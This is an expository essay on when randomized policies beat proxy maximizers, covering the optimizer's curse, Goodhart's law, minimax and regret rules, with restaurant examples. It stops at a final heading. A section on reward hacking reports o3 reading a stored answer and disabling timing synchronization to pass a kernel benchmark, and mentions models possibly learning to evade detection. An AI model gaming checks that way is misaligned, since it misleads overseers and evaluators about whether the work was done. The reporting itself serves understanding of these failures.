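# When randomized policies outperform optimizers under a misspecified objective

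## What goes wrong when an agent maximizes the wrong objective?

Decision theory usually advises an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, to score every action and take the one with the highest score. This works well if the score measures what somebody wants, but usually it measures only something close to that. Exam results stand in for education, and sales stand in for how useful a product is. An agent that searches hard for the highest score will then tend to choose actions whose scores overstate their value, and the harder it searches, the worse this can get.

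One proposed remedy is to let the agent choose partly at random. In some problems, a random rule has a better guarantee than any rule that always picks the same action, even though a coin toss carries no information about which action is better. In others, randomness adds nothing. Telling these problems apart requires some definitions and a clear understanding of how a score can be misleading.

### A booking app and its review scores

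Suppose a traveller with one evening in an unfamiliar city lets an app choose a restaurant. Each restaurant the app could book is an *action*. The *true objective* is the function that assigns each restaurant a number from 0 to 10 for how much the traveller would enjoy dinner there. The app doesn't have access to this function. It has only review scores, also out of 10, which serve as its *proxy*, a function that approximates the true objective. A proxy is *misspecified* if it differs from the true objective on at least one available action, as nearly every proxy does in practice.

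A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. The *maximizer* is the policy that always takes an action with the highest proxy score. Mathematicians write this operation as arg max, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, says that most optimization is some variant of it. A *randomized policy* assigns probabilities to actions and then draws one at random. Its *expected value* is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 40% chance of a 9 and a 60% chance of a 4 has an expected value of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6. An app that books different places on different nights because the scores have changed is still a maximizer, since it doesn't choose at random.

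### The optimizer's curse

Even unbiased errors in review scores can make the app overestimate the restaurant it picks. Suppose the city has 100 restaurants, all with a true quality of 6, and each review score equals 6 plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is correct on average, but the highest is nearly always too high because it includes the largest of the 100 errors.

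The size of the effect is easy to work out. The chance that one error falls below x is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance that all 100 do is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰. That reaches one half at about x = 2.46. The average of the largest error is

100 ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)⁹⁹ dx,

where φ is the normal density. The integral has no neat closed form, but the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts it at 2.51. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) leads to the same figure by another route: the gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws averages 5.015, and by symmetry half of that lies above the mean. So the app books a place with a score of about 8.5, and the traveller eats a 6. More options make it worse, though slowly. The overstatement averages 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten, and still only about 6.4 for ten billion.

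Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*, arguing that an analyst who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with picking the best treatment from randomized experiments, derives the upward bias from Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the averages, whether or not the estimates are normally distributed. The bias shrinks when the options really differ, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often. For three options, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are separated by one standard deviation of the error, and 0.07 when they are separated by three.

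The traveller expected 8.5 and got 6, but the app did not make a bad choice, because every other restaurant would also have been a 6. *Regret* is the shortfall between what a rule achieves and what the best action for the actual situation would have achieved, and here it is zero. Disappointment is the shortfall from what the traveller expected, and it is a reason to choose differently only if another choice would have done better.

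The standard remedy for the disappointment is Bayesian. The agent starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the true values before seeing any scores, and adjusts each score towards the values the prior makes likely. If the restaurants' true values vary around 6 with standard deviation 1, and the errors also have standard deviation 1, the best estimate is halfway between the score and 6, so an 8.5 becomes 7.25. Every score moves halfway to 6, so the ranking doesn't change and the app books the same restaurant, but with a more accurate forecast.

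Sometimes the correction also changes which option the agent chooses. Demski and Garrabrant give an example where the true value is normal with variance 1 and the proxy equals the true value plus or minus 10, with even odds. A proxy reading of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, and a reading of −8 almost certainly means a true value of 2, so a Bayesian chooses the option with the −8 reading. Whether or not the correction changes the choice, an agent with a prior it can rely on doesn't need to randomize, because it can maximize the corrected score.

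### Goodhart's law

The harder cases are those where the proxy's errors are systematic and largest where the proxy is highest. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant use *Goodhart's law* to mean that optimization magnifies small differences between a stated goal and the real one. Among the four mechanisms they distinguish, the regressional kind is the optimizer's curse again. A coach who picks basketball players on height alone will get a team that plays worse than the usual link between height and skill would suggest. The causal kind arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial kind, other agents deliberately manipulate the proxy.

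The remaining mechanism, extremal Goodhart, matters most for what follows. The proxy tracks the goal well over the ordinary range, but hard optimization pushes the agent out of that range. For example, review scores between 5 and 8 may closely track the quality of a restaurant's cooking, while a perfect 10 from 400 reviewers is more likely to have been faked by a marketing agency. Weak optimization may not reveal the problem, because a user who settles for a 7 never encounters the fake 10s.

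*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a small, noise-free example of this failure. A decision maker picks a treatment level between 0 and 1. The true outcome is a piecewise linear function of that level that peaks at t₀, where it equals y_max, but the decision maker relies on a misspecified model of it. The level that looks best under that model has a predicted outcome of (1 + t₀) × y_max / 2 and a true outcome of zero. With t₀ = 0.8 and y_max = 10, the predicted outcome is 9 and the true outcome is 0, while choosing t₀ would have given 10. Averaging more measurements would not help, because there is no noise. The failure can occur even if the model is accurate on typical data, because optimizing moves the decision to a level where the model is inaccurate.

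The 100 equal restaurants produce a disappointment of 2.5 and no regret, while this model produces a disappointment of 9 and a regret of 10. In principle, a good enough prior would fix the second problem as well, by properly weighing the chance that a spectacular score is false. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this would help much in practice. The correction is only as good as the prior, and the agent is searching for the proposals that look best under that prior. It seems reasonable to want a rule that depends less on the prior.

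### A documented case of reward hacking

Machine learning has a close counterpart to fake reviews in *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that gets a high score without doing the task. It can arise in language models because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear example. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scoring code compared the kernel's output with a precomputed correct answer and timed the run. o3's program traced back through the running software to find the stored answer and returned it. It also disabled the synchronization step that the timing depended on. The program therefore counted as a correct, almost instant kernel under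 the proxy, but it was worthless under the true objective because it did none of the required computation during scoring.

The model understood what the user wanted. When METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Its access to the proxy may have mattered more. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of research engineering tasks where the model could read the whole scoring function. Those tasks were also harder, which may explain some of the difference. Human testers had a cash incentive to score well on the same tasks, and METR knows of only one instance of a person doing something similar, though people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

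Calling o3 a maximizer in the strict sense would be too strong. As METR points out, the model received no reward for its scores in these tests, and its behaviour is better read as a habit that was rewarded in training. There is still a gap between the proxy and the true objective, and by the following year it was making measurements unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and METR considers neither figure robust.

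Reward hacking rates vary widely among newer models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports December tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low rates are good news if they reflect better behaviour, but METR had warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that visible misbehaviour could also fall sharply because models have learned to evade detection. In that case, the measured rate would be another proxy that diverges from its goal.

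### Three rules to compare

The traveller now has three restaurants on the list. The Anchor has a score of 9, the Bistro a 6 and the Canteen a 3. The traveller has learned that either the Anchor or the Bistro bought its reviews and serves food worth 0, but not which one. The other scores are accurate, so there are two possible *states* of the world.

| Policy | True value if the Anchor bought its reviews | True value if the Bistro bought its reviews | Worst case |
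|---|---|---|---|
| Book the Anchor | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Book the Bistro | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Book the Canteen | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Draw: Anchor 40%, Bistro 60% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The *worst case* for a policy is the state in which its expected true value is lowest, and that lowest value is its *worst-case guarantee*. A *minimax rule* minimizes the largest expected loss across states. If loss is true value with the sign reversed, the minimax rule has the highest worst-case guarantee.

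The proxy maximizer books the Anchor, which guarantees 0. Under the worst-case criterion, the best single action is the Canteen, which guarantees 3, and the best randomized policy is the 40/60 draw between the Anchor and the Bistro, which guarantees 3.6. No other mixture does better, because a larger share for the Anchor lowers the result if the Anchor bought its reviews, and a smaller share lowers it if the Bistro did. Any probability moved to the Canteen yields 3 instead of 3.6.

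This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It concerns the average before the draw, and on the night itself the traveller eats a 0, a 6 or a 9. It also has a price. A traveller with a trustworthy prior of 50% on each state would value the Anchor at 4.5 and should book it, as the maximizer does. And the worst case looks different in terms of regret. The Canteen's regret reaches 6, because the Anchor might have been a 9, and the Anchor's regret also reaches 6, so on that measure the cautious choice is no better than the reckless one. (A draw with 60% on the Anchor and 40% on the Bistro brings the largest expected regret down to 3.6.)

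The randomized policy beats the maximizer by 3.6 to 0, but most of that gain comes from caution. Booking the Canteen every time would give 3, and the draw adds only the remaining 0.6. If the Canteen were worth 4 instead of 3, the 40/60 draw would still beat the maximizer by 3.6 to 0, but the best policy would be to book the Canteen with certainty. A single action is just a randomized policy that puts probability 1 on one choice, so the best randomized policy can never have a lower guarantee than the best single action. Beating the maximizer doesn't show that it has a higher one. Quantilizers, which draw at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions, can also beat a maximizer through caution alone.

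## When does a coin flip lower the worst-case loss?

In the restaurant example, booking the Canteen guaranteed 3 and the 40/60 draw guaranteed 3.6, so the draw guaranteed 0.6 more than the safest single booking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory that explains this gain and published it in full in 1950. It needs only a set of actions, a set of possible states, and a number for how bad each action is in each state.

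### Wald's framework

A state in Wald's theory is a full description of what the decision maker doesn't know. For an agent with a misspecified proxy, each state is a candidate for the true objective, as the traveller's two states were. The *loss* of an action in a given state can be either the negative of its true value or its regret.

Often the decision maker sees some data before acting. A *decision rule* then assigns an action to every possible data set. Wald measured a rule's performance in a given state by its *risk*, which is its average loss over the data sets that could arise in that state. The rule's *risk function* gives its risk in each state. Usually the risk functions of different rules cross, so no rule has the lowest risk in every state. The minimax criterion chooses the rule whose maximum risk is lowest.

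Manski (2022) points out in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that data can help in two ways. They can carry information about the state, and they make the choice of action random to someone planning before the data arrive. The output of a random number generator is a data set that makes the choice random but carries no information about the state. On this view, choosing a rule amounts to choosing a probability for each action. Without a source of randomness, those probabilities can only be 0 or 1.

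Collecting more data doesn't always solve the problem. Economists call a state *partially identified* if even unlimited data of the available kind would be consistent with several possibilities. The traveller may be in this position, because another thousand reviews from the same website would not show which restaurant bought its reviews.

Wald's minimax problem has the form of a game. The decision maker picks probabilities for the actions, and an imaginary opponent, "nature", sees those probabilities and picks the state with the highest expected loss. The opponent is only a device for calculating the worst case, so the method doesn't assume that the world is hostile. Randomizing can lower the worst-case loss only because nature picks the state without knowing which action is drawn.

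### The set of attainable risks

With two states, we can plot each action as a point on a graph. Loss is 10 minus true value. The horizontal axis shows the loss if the Anchor bought its reviews, and the vertical axis shows the loss if the Bistro did. The Anchor is at (10, 1), the Bistro at (4, 10) and the Canteen at (7, 7).

In any state, the expected loss of a randomized policy is

R(p, θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ R(dᵢ, θ),

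where pᵢ is the probability of action dᵢ and θ is the state. The probabilities are the same in every state. A draw between the Anchor and the Bistro therefore lands somewhere on the straight line between their two points, and draws among all three restaurants fill in the triangle. In general, randomizing turns a scatter of separate points into their *convex hull*, the shape that a rubber band would enclose if someone stretched it around them. With more states the graph has more dimensions, but the construction is the same.

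A point's worst-case loss is its larger coordinate, so the points with a worst-case loss of at most c lie below and to the left of the corner (c, c). As c increases from a small value, the minimax rule is the point where this region first touches the set of attainable points. If the agent must pick a single restaurant, first contact occurs at c = 7, at the Canteen. If the agent may randomize, it occurs at c = 6.4, on the line between the Anchor and the Bistro, which corresponds to the earlier guaranteed value of 3.6. A Canteen worth 4 would be at (6, 6), below that line, so the region would touch it first and the coin would not help.

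A draw between two actions helps when each does well in the states where the other does badly. If both are at their worst in the same state, the draw averages two bad results there, and its worst case cannot be better than that of the better action. Manski states that, under the worst-case value criterion, if two actions can take their lowest values in the same state, the decision maker should choose the one with the higher minimum and not randomize. If the minima are equal, randomizing makes no difference.

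### What the minimax theorem adds

The traveller might wonder whether some cleverer lottery guarantees more than 3.6. The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, gives a way to check. In its basic form it covers zero-sum games, where one player's loss is the other's gain, with finitely many options on each side. It reads

min over p of max over θ of R(p, θ) = max over π of min over d of R(d, π),

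where π is a probability distribution over states and R(d, π) is the average loss of action d under it. On the left, the agent commits to a lottery and nature replies with the worst state. On the right, nature commits to a distribution over states and the agent replies with the best action. The theorem says that the two orders of play give the same number.

To apply it, suppose that the Anchor is the fraud with probability 60%. The Anchor is then worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 on average, the Bistro 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, and the Canteen 3. No lottery can average more than 3.6 under these probabilities, so none can guarantee more than 3.6 in both states. The 40/60 draw guarantees 3.6, so it is optimal.

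The equality fails if the agent may not randomize. The best single booking guarantees the traveller 3, but if nature commits first, the traveller can always get at least 3.6. Randomizing closes this gap by raising the guarantee by 0.6.

Statisticians call nature's 60/40 distribution the *least favourable prior*. An agent who believed it could just book the Anchor and would gain nothing from the draw.

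### Regret with two actions

Randomizing is useful much more often when the loss is regret. In every state, the best action has zero regret, so if only two actions are available, they can't both have their largest regret in the same state.

Call the actions a and b, and suppose that each is strictly better than the other in at least one state. Let A be the largest regret of a, which occurs in some state where b is better, and let B be the largest regret of b. The agent takes b with probability p. In states where b is better, the agent suffers regret only if it draws a, so its expected regret is at most (1 − p)A. In states where a is better, its expected regret is at most pB. The largest expected regret is therefore

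max{(1 − p)A, pB}.

The first term falls as p rises and the second term grows, so the maximum is smallest where the two are equal. That gives

p = A / (A + B), with a largest expected regret of AB / (A + B).

An agent that cannot randomize can do no better than min(A, B). The randomized figure is always lower, because it equals min(A, B) multiplied by max(A, B) / (A + B), a fraction below 1. Manski gives both results and concludes that the minimax-regret rule always randomizes between two actions when neither dominates the other.

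Suppose the traveller knows that dinner at a familiar restaurant is worth 7, while dinner at a new place next door could be worth anything from 1 to 9. The largest possible regret is A = 9 − 7 = 2 from choosing the familiar restaurant and B = 7 − 1 = 6 from choosing the new one. The formula puts a probability of 2/8, or 25%, on the new place.

| Policy | Regret if the new place is worth 9 | Regret if the new place is worth 1 | Largest regret |
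|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar place | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| New place | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Draw: familiar 75%, new 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The draw lowers the largest expected regret by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5. In general, the reduction is min(A, B) / (A + B) of the best single action's regret. It is largest, at one half, when the two mistakes are equally bad (A = B), and it falls below 5% when one is twenty times as bad as the other.

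Two people who agree on the facts and both care about the worst case can still disagree about whether to toss a coin, if one wants to limit regret and the other wants to guarantee value. In the same example, the familiar place guarantees a value of 7, while the draw guarantees an expected value of only 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.5. Both restaurants are at their lowest values when the new place is worth 1, so a traveller who cares about guaranteed value should go to the familiar place every time.

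The result also depends on there being only two actions. Suppose a third restaurant's dinner falls short of the best available by exactly 1, whatever the new place is worth. Booking it with certainty has a largest regret of 1, which is lower than the 1.5 from the draw, and mixing it with either of the others raises that maximum. A good compromise can therefore make the coin unnecessary under regret, as a better Canteen did under guaranteed value.

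### When the distribution is uncertain

Many practical decisions are choices among gambles. A manager choosing a project doesn't know how it will turn out, and may not know the odds either. In *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) ask when a random choice can lower risk. They separate the case in which the decision maker knows the probability distribution from the case of *ambiguity*, in which several distributions are possible. They use a *risk measure*, a formula that assigns each gamble a single number, where lower is better. The simplest example is the negative of the expected value.

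With a known distribution, either of two conditions is enough to rule out any gain from randomizing:

- The risk measure is convex, meaning that a blend of two positions is never riskier than the weighted average of their risks, and the set of available decisions is also convex, so that the decision maker can actually choose the blend.
- The risk measure is *mixture-quasiconcave*, meaning that a lottery between two gambles is never less risky than the safer of the two. The set of decisions can then have any shape.

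Most common risk measures satisfy the second condition, including expected utility, the variance-based measure from portfolio theory and value-at-risk, a loss threshold that banks use. Mean semi-variance is an exception. It is the negative of the expected value plus a penalty for squared shortfalls below the mean. Delage and colleagues give an example with five projects, each equally likely to have a low or a high outcome. The best single project has a risk of −0.53, while a lottery that picks one project with 81% probability and another with 19% lowers the risk to −0.69. Randomizing helps here even though the manager knows all the odds, but only because the risk measure is unusual.

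A coin flip can lower the worst-case expected loss when the probabilities are unknown. In a game based on economist Daniel Ellsberg's famous urn, a player names red or blue and then draws a ball from an urn containing unknown proportions of the two colours. The player loses $1 if the ball has the named colour and wins $1 otherwise. Whichever colour the player names, every ball might have it, so the worst case is a certain loss of $1. If the player picks the colour by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a match is one half whatever the urn contains, and the worst-case expected result rises from −$1 to $0.

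Randomizing helps more when there are more colours. With K possible colours and a uniform draw among them, the player loses with probability 1/K, so the expected result is 1 − 2/K dollars. For ten colours that is a gain of 80 cents, while naming any fixed colour loses $1 for certain in the worst case. Delage and colleagues use this game to prove that, for a broad class of risk measures, some decision problem exists in which a lottery is strictly better than every single action. The theorem covers any risk measure that evaluates a decision under its worst possible distribution, falls by a dollar when every outcome improves by a dollar, never rises when outcomes improve, and changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. The proof chooses K large enough that a 1/K chance of losing $1 counts as less risky than losing $1 for certain.

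This is an existence result, so it doesn't show that randomizing helps in most ambiguous problems. The continuity condition also matters because it excludes a decision maker who looks only at the worst possible outcome. Such a player can still lose $1 after tossing the coin, so the toss doesn't help. Likewise, a traveller who cares only about the worst possible dinner would prefer the Canteen's certain 3 to a draw that can end in a 0.

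The five projects show the effect at a more realistic scale. Delage and colleagues now let the odds of the low outcomes vary, and the manager maximizes the worst-case expected value. The best single project guarantees an expected $0.50 million, while a lottery that picks among the three most profitable projects with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23% guarantees $1.48 million. Each of those three projects is certain to fail under some permitted distribution, so it is a poor choice on its own. But the permitted changes share a fixed budget, and making one project certain to fail uses all of it. The lottery's expected value is about $2.31 million at the original odds, and making any one of its three projects certain to fail lowers that by about $0.83 million, which leaves the guaranteed $1.48 million.

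### Splitting can replace the coin

An investor choosing between two funds can put half the money in each instead of flipping a coin. Delage and colleagues prove that under a convex risk measure, such a blend is always at least as good as a lottery with the same proportions. The lottery has the same average result as the blend but adds the uncertainty of the draw. In the urn game, a player who could put 50 cents on each colour would end with $0, while a player who tosses a coin wins or loses $1.

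A coin flip can't improve on the best available decision if the set of decisions and the risk measure are both convex, even under ambiguity. Hedging against several possible states lowers the worst-case loss, and a coin flip is a way to hedge when the actions themselves can't be divided.

Manski notes that when a health authority must choose between two treatments for a large population of patients who look alike, p in the regret formula can be the fraction who get treatment b instead of the probability that everyone does. With A = 2 and B = 6, giving b to a quarter of the patients limits the largest average regret to 1.5, the same as the lottery. The traveller could similarly have a starter at the Anchor and a main course at the Bistro, provided that the value of the evening is the weighted average of the two. Splitting a choice often doesn't give that average. Half of one computer program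 joined to half of another usually does nothing useful, and a company that can afford one warehouse can't build 40% of it in one city and 60% in another.

### How much a lottery can save

*The value of randomized solutions in mixed-integer distributionally robust optimization problems* (Delage and Saif, 2018) begins with a two-site version of a standard operations research problem, choosing where to open a warehouse. Opening a warehouse costs f at either site. Demand at each site is uncertain, and the company knows only that total demand is at most d. Serving customers from the other site costs c per unit of demand.

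If the company opens one facility, all the demand might appear at the other location, so the worst-case cost is f + cd. Opening both facilities costs 2f, which is no better if f is at least cd. If the company tosses a fair coin to decide where to build, each unit of demand has an even chance of being at the wrong site, so the worst-case expected cost is f + cd/2. With f = cd = 10, the coin lowers the cost from 20 to 15, or by 25%, the largest percentage saving possible in this example. With f = 30 and cd = 10, the cost falls from 40 to 35, or by 12.5%. If f is less than cd, building at both sites costs less than the worst case for one site, and the coin stops helping once f drops to cd/2.

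For larger problems, Delage and Saif prove a limit on the saving that is often easy to compute. Let the company choose fractions of facilities, even though it can't build them. This *convex relaxation* of the problem has a worst-case cost no higher than that of the best lottery, because any lottery has an average decision, and under their assumption of convex costs and a convex risk measure that average decision is at least as good as the lottery. So

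best relaxed cost ≤ best randomized cost ≤ best deterministic cost,

and the saving from randomizing can't exceed the difference between the two ends.

The limit is exact under three conditions: the decision maker minimizes worst-case expected cost, the cost is linear in the decision (apart from a constant), and the relaxation contains nothing outside the convex hull of the real options. Any lottery over real decisions that averages to the best fractional decision is then optimal. In the two-site example, half a facility at each site has a worst-case cost of f + cd/2, the same as the coin flip.

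Delage and Saif's experiments show that the saving from randomizing varies widely between kinds of problem. In the assignment problem, a planner matches supply points one to one with demand points, and the cost of each pair is uncertain. The planner has ten past observations of the costs and guards against every distribution within a given distance of them. In a July 2018 version of the paper, Delage and Saif tested twenty random problems with 15 points on each side and found that randomizing cut the worst-case expected cost by up to 31%. In the 2019 revision, with 100 points on each side, the saving reached 47% in one problem and averaged 44% at an intermediate level of ambiguity.

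The limit on how much costs can increase explains the size of these savings. A fixed plan for 100 points uses only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs, so the whole increase can fall on those. A lottery over many plans spreads its exposure over far more pairs. The saving disappears when there is no ambiguity, because the planner knows the distribution and has nothing to hedge against. It also disappears when ambiguity is so great that every cost can rise to its maximum at once, because all the plans then share the same worst state.

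In facility location, the savings were small, never exceeding 1.87% in the revised tests when facilities had unlimited capacity. The relaxation had already limited them to below 2%. One reason is that the best fractional solution to this problem is usually close to a whole-number one, so a lottery can improve little. With limited capacity, the largest saving was 3.77%. All these problems used artificial data, and the percentages are reductions in worst-case expected cost, so they don't show what a company would save in an ordinary year.

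The optimal lottery can also be complicated, drawing from as many as 1,890 plans in the larger assignment problems. But Delage and Saif report that their algorithm typically achieved more than 90% of the improvement in its first few steps, so a planner could stop early and still do much better than with a fixed plan.

### Computing an approximate minimax rule

The formula gives the right probabilities when there are two actions. With a thousand actions and infinitely many states, finding them requires a search, and finding an exact minimax solution is computationally intractable in general. In *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead look for an *ε-minimax* rule, whose worst-case expected loss is within a chosen tolerance ε of the lowest possible.

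Randomizing makes the search easier. The worst-case loss is a convex function of the probabilities, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. They use an existing method called Hedge, which works as follows:

1. Give every action the same weight, and use the weights as probabilities.
2. Find the state in which the current lottery has the highest expected loss.
3. Reduce the weight of each action according to its loss in that state, by multiplying it by exp(−η × loss), where η is a small step size.
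4. Repeat, and at the end report the average of the probabilities over all rounds.

In the choice between the familiar and the new restaurant, losses are at most M = 6, so for a tolerance of ε = 0.1 the recommended step size is ε/M², or about 0.0028. At 50/50, the worst state is the one where the new place is worth 1, so the new place's weight falls by about 1.7% per round while the familiar place's weight stays the same. After 66 rounds, the probability of choosing the new place is just below 25%. The worst state is now the one where the new place is worth 9, and the familiar place's weight starts to fall instead. From then on, the probabilities stay close to 75% for the familiar place and 25% for the new one.

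Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds, rounded up, are always enough, where I is the number of actions. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, and the number of actions enters only through its logarithm. With losses between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a million actions, 2,764 rounds suffice. Each round takes one search for a worst state, while finding the best single action by checking each one would take a million searches. The randomized policy can therefore have a better guarantee and also take fewer searches to compute.

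One test of the method used a problem with a known answer. A policy maker has a noisy estimate of a policy's effect in one population and must decide whether to adopt it in another, where the effect may differ by up to 2 units. The lowest possible worst-case regret is exactly 1. The algorithm chose a lottery over 500 rules of the form "adopt if the estimate is above c". After 7,953 rounds, which took about 30 seconds on a laptop, the lottery's worst-case regret was at most 1.0033.

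The run also produces a certificate of how close its lottery is to optimal. The distribution of worst-case states across the rounds approximates the least favourable prior. The average loss of the best action under that distribution is a lower limit on the worst-case loss that any lottery over the listed actions can achieve. The worst-case loss of the run's own lottery is an upper limit on the lowest achievable value. A user can stop once the two limits are close enough, often well before the recommended number of rounds.

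The second step is the hard one for an agent with a misspecified proxy. The agent must search all the candidate objectives for the one under which the current lottery does worst. This is easy for two restaurants and possible for a well-defined statistical model, but it is much less clear how anyone would do it for all the things a person might want from a computer program. The guarantee also fails if the true objective isn't among the candidates.

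Even where the search is feasible, the resulting lottery seldom gives every option the same probability. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also use the method to choose where to run a policy experiment whose results must apply elsewhere. Picking a site uniformly at random, which is common practice, was generally not ε-minimax. The better lotteries gave some sites higher probabilities based on their local characteristics, and when one site most closely resembled every place of interest, the algorithm gave it a probability of almost 1.

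## When does randomizing gain nothing?

The 40/60 draw between the Anchor and the Bistro guarantees an expected 3.6 to a traveller who doesn't know how likely each is to have bought its reviews. A traveller who can assign a probability to each possibility, and trusts those probabilities, gains nothing from the draw. Randomizing also gains nothing against an opponent who moves after seeing the result.

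### One prior over the states

Let πⱼ be the probability that the agent assigns to state θⱼ, and let U(a, θⱼ) be the true value of action a in that state. The expected value of the action is then V(a) = Σⱼ πⱼ U(a, θⱼ). A randomized policy that takes action aᵢ with probability pᵢ has the expected value

Σⱼ πⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ U(aᵢ, θⱼ) = Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ πⱼ U(aᵢ, θⱼ) = Σᵢ pᵢ V(aᵢ).

We can swap the two sums because the probabilities of the draw are the same in every state. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the values V(aᵢ), and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. So some action does at least as well as the lottery, and the lottery matches the best action only if every action it might draw is tied for best.

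For example, at even odds on who bought the reviews, the Anchor is worth 4.5 and the Bistro 3. The 40/60 draw is worth 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6, which is 0.9 less than booking the Anchor.

Randomizing still gains nothing if the traveller dislikes risk. Suppose the traveller minds a terrible dinner so much that the square root of the true value is a better measure of how the evening feels. The Anchor then averages 1.5, the Bistro 1.22, the Canteen 1.73 and the draw only 1.33, so the traveller should book the Canteen. A cautious Bayesian can hedge by picking a safe action rather than by randomizing.

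The same holds for an agent that is unsure what its designer wants. Each candidate Uⱼ for the true objective counts as a state, and πⱼ is its probability once the agent has taken its evidence into account. The agent should maximize the *posterior mean objective*,

Ū(a) = Σⱼ πⱼ Uⱼ(a).

Maximizing the average over candidate objectives can lead to a different choice from maximizing the most probable candidate. Suppose an app assigns a 60% probability to its user wanting a lively evening and 40% to the user wanting a quiet one. A bar is worth 10 to a user who wants a lively evening and 0 to one who wants a quiet one. A tea room is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, and a garden restaurant is worth 7 to either. The averages are 6 for the bar, 4 for the tea room and 7 for the garden restaurant, so the app should book the garden restaurant, even though it isn't the best choice under either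 candidate. Choosing randomly between the bar and the tea room gives an average of at most 6.

The calculation needs the candidate objectives to share a common scale, because multiplying one objective's values by 100 would make it outweigh the others. It also needs a trustworthy prior, and an agent without one can't use this argument to reject randomizing.

### What the proof leaves for a coin to do

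The philosopher Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, puts the result in a more general form. Let V assign a value to every lottery over actions. If V is convex, meaning that

V(rp + (1 − r)q) ≤ rV(p) + (1 − r)V(q)

for any lotteries p and q and any r between 0 and 1, then no lottery is better than the best single action. Expected value satisfies this with equality. Worst-case value doesn't satisfy it, since the Anchor and the Bistro each guarantee 0 while the draw between them guarantees 3.6. Anyone who argues that randomizing is strictly better therefore has to reject convexity somewhere.

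An agent that maximizes expected value therefore has no use for randomizing except to break ties. Buridan's donkey, stuck between two equally good piles of hay, may toss a coin, but any other way of choosing a pile is just as good. A Bayesian has no special reason to randomize even in games. A rock-paper-scissors player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to play each move can play anything. If rock seems even slightly more likely than the others, playing paper is strictly better than any mixture.

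Icard accepts that real agents often can't form a sensible prior in time. A footballer taking a penalty has a fraction of a second to outguess the goalkeeper, but picking a side at random gives an even chance of choosing the side that the goalkeeper doesn't. If an agent has no time to think further and the best option it has found is to toss a coin, it should toss the coin. This doesn't show that the coin beats what the footballer would have chosen after a week of studying the goalkeeper. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that anyone willing to think more can always find a nonrandomized method that does better. Icard gives a counterexample involving memory.

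### Agents that can't remember

A driver will pass 35 stop signs at empty crossings. Each crossing has a 10% chance of being watched by a patrol officer, and a ticket costs 20, so each skipped stop costs 2 on average. Each stop wears out the car more than the last, and K stops cost 1.1ᴷ in total.

| Policy | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Skip every sign | 71.0 |
| Stop at every sign | 28.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 10% | 27.4 |
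| Stop at exactly 32 signs and skip 3 | 27.1 |

The best plan is to skip exactly three signs, which requires counting the skips so far. A driver who can't remember earlier signs has only two deterministic policies, always skipping and always stopping. Choosing at random, independently at each sign, beats both, with an expected cost of 7 for tickets plus 1.09³⁵ (about 20.4) for wear.

This doesn't contradict the proof. Tossing a coin once at the start of the trip to choose between always skipping and always stopping would cost between 28.1 and 71 on average. Randomizing at every sign produces mixed sequences of stops and skips, which a driver without memory can't produce by following a fixed rule, even one chosen at random at the start.

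Randomizing can also help an agent that is learning. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely, and an observer can remember only a current guess. The best deterministic rule starts with 99% and switches permanently to 90% at the first tails. Icard reports that this rule is right about 68% of the time after 100 flips, but only 57% after 200 and hardly better than chance after 500, because even the 99% coin eventually lands tails. The best random rule switches back to 99% with a probability of about 3% after each heads. It is right about 77% of the time, however long the flips continue.

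Pigeons seem to use the same advantage. In an experiment by Machado that Icard describes, birds earned food by pecking two keys so that all short sequences of left and right came up equally often. They learned a simple repeating pattern when that was enough, but when the task required an eight-peck pattern, nearly all of them ended up pecking in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

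### What nature knows when it moves

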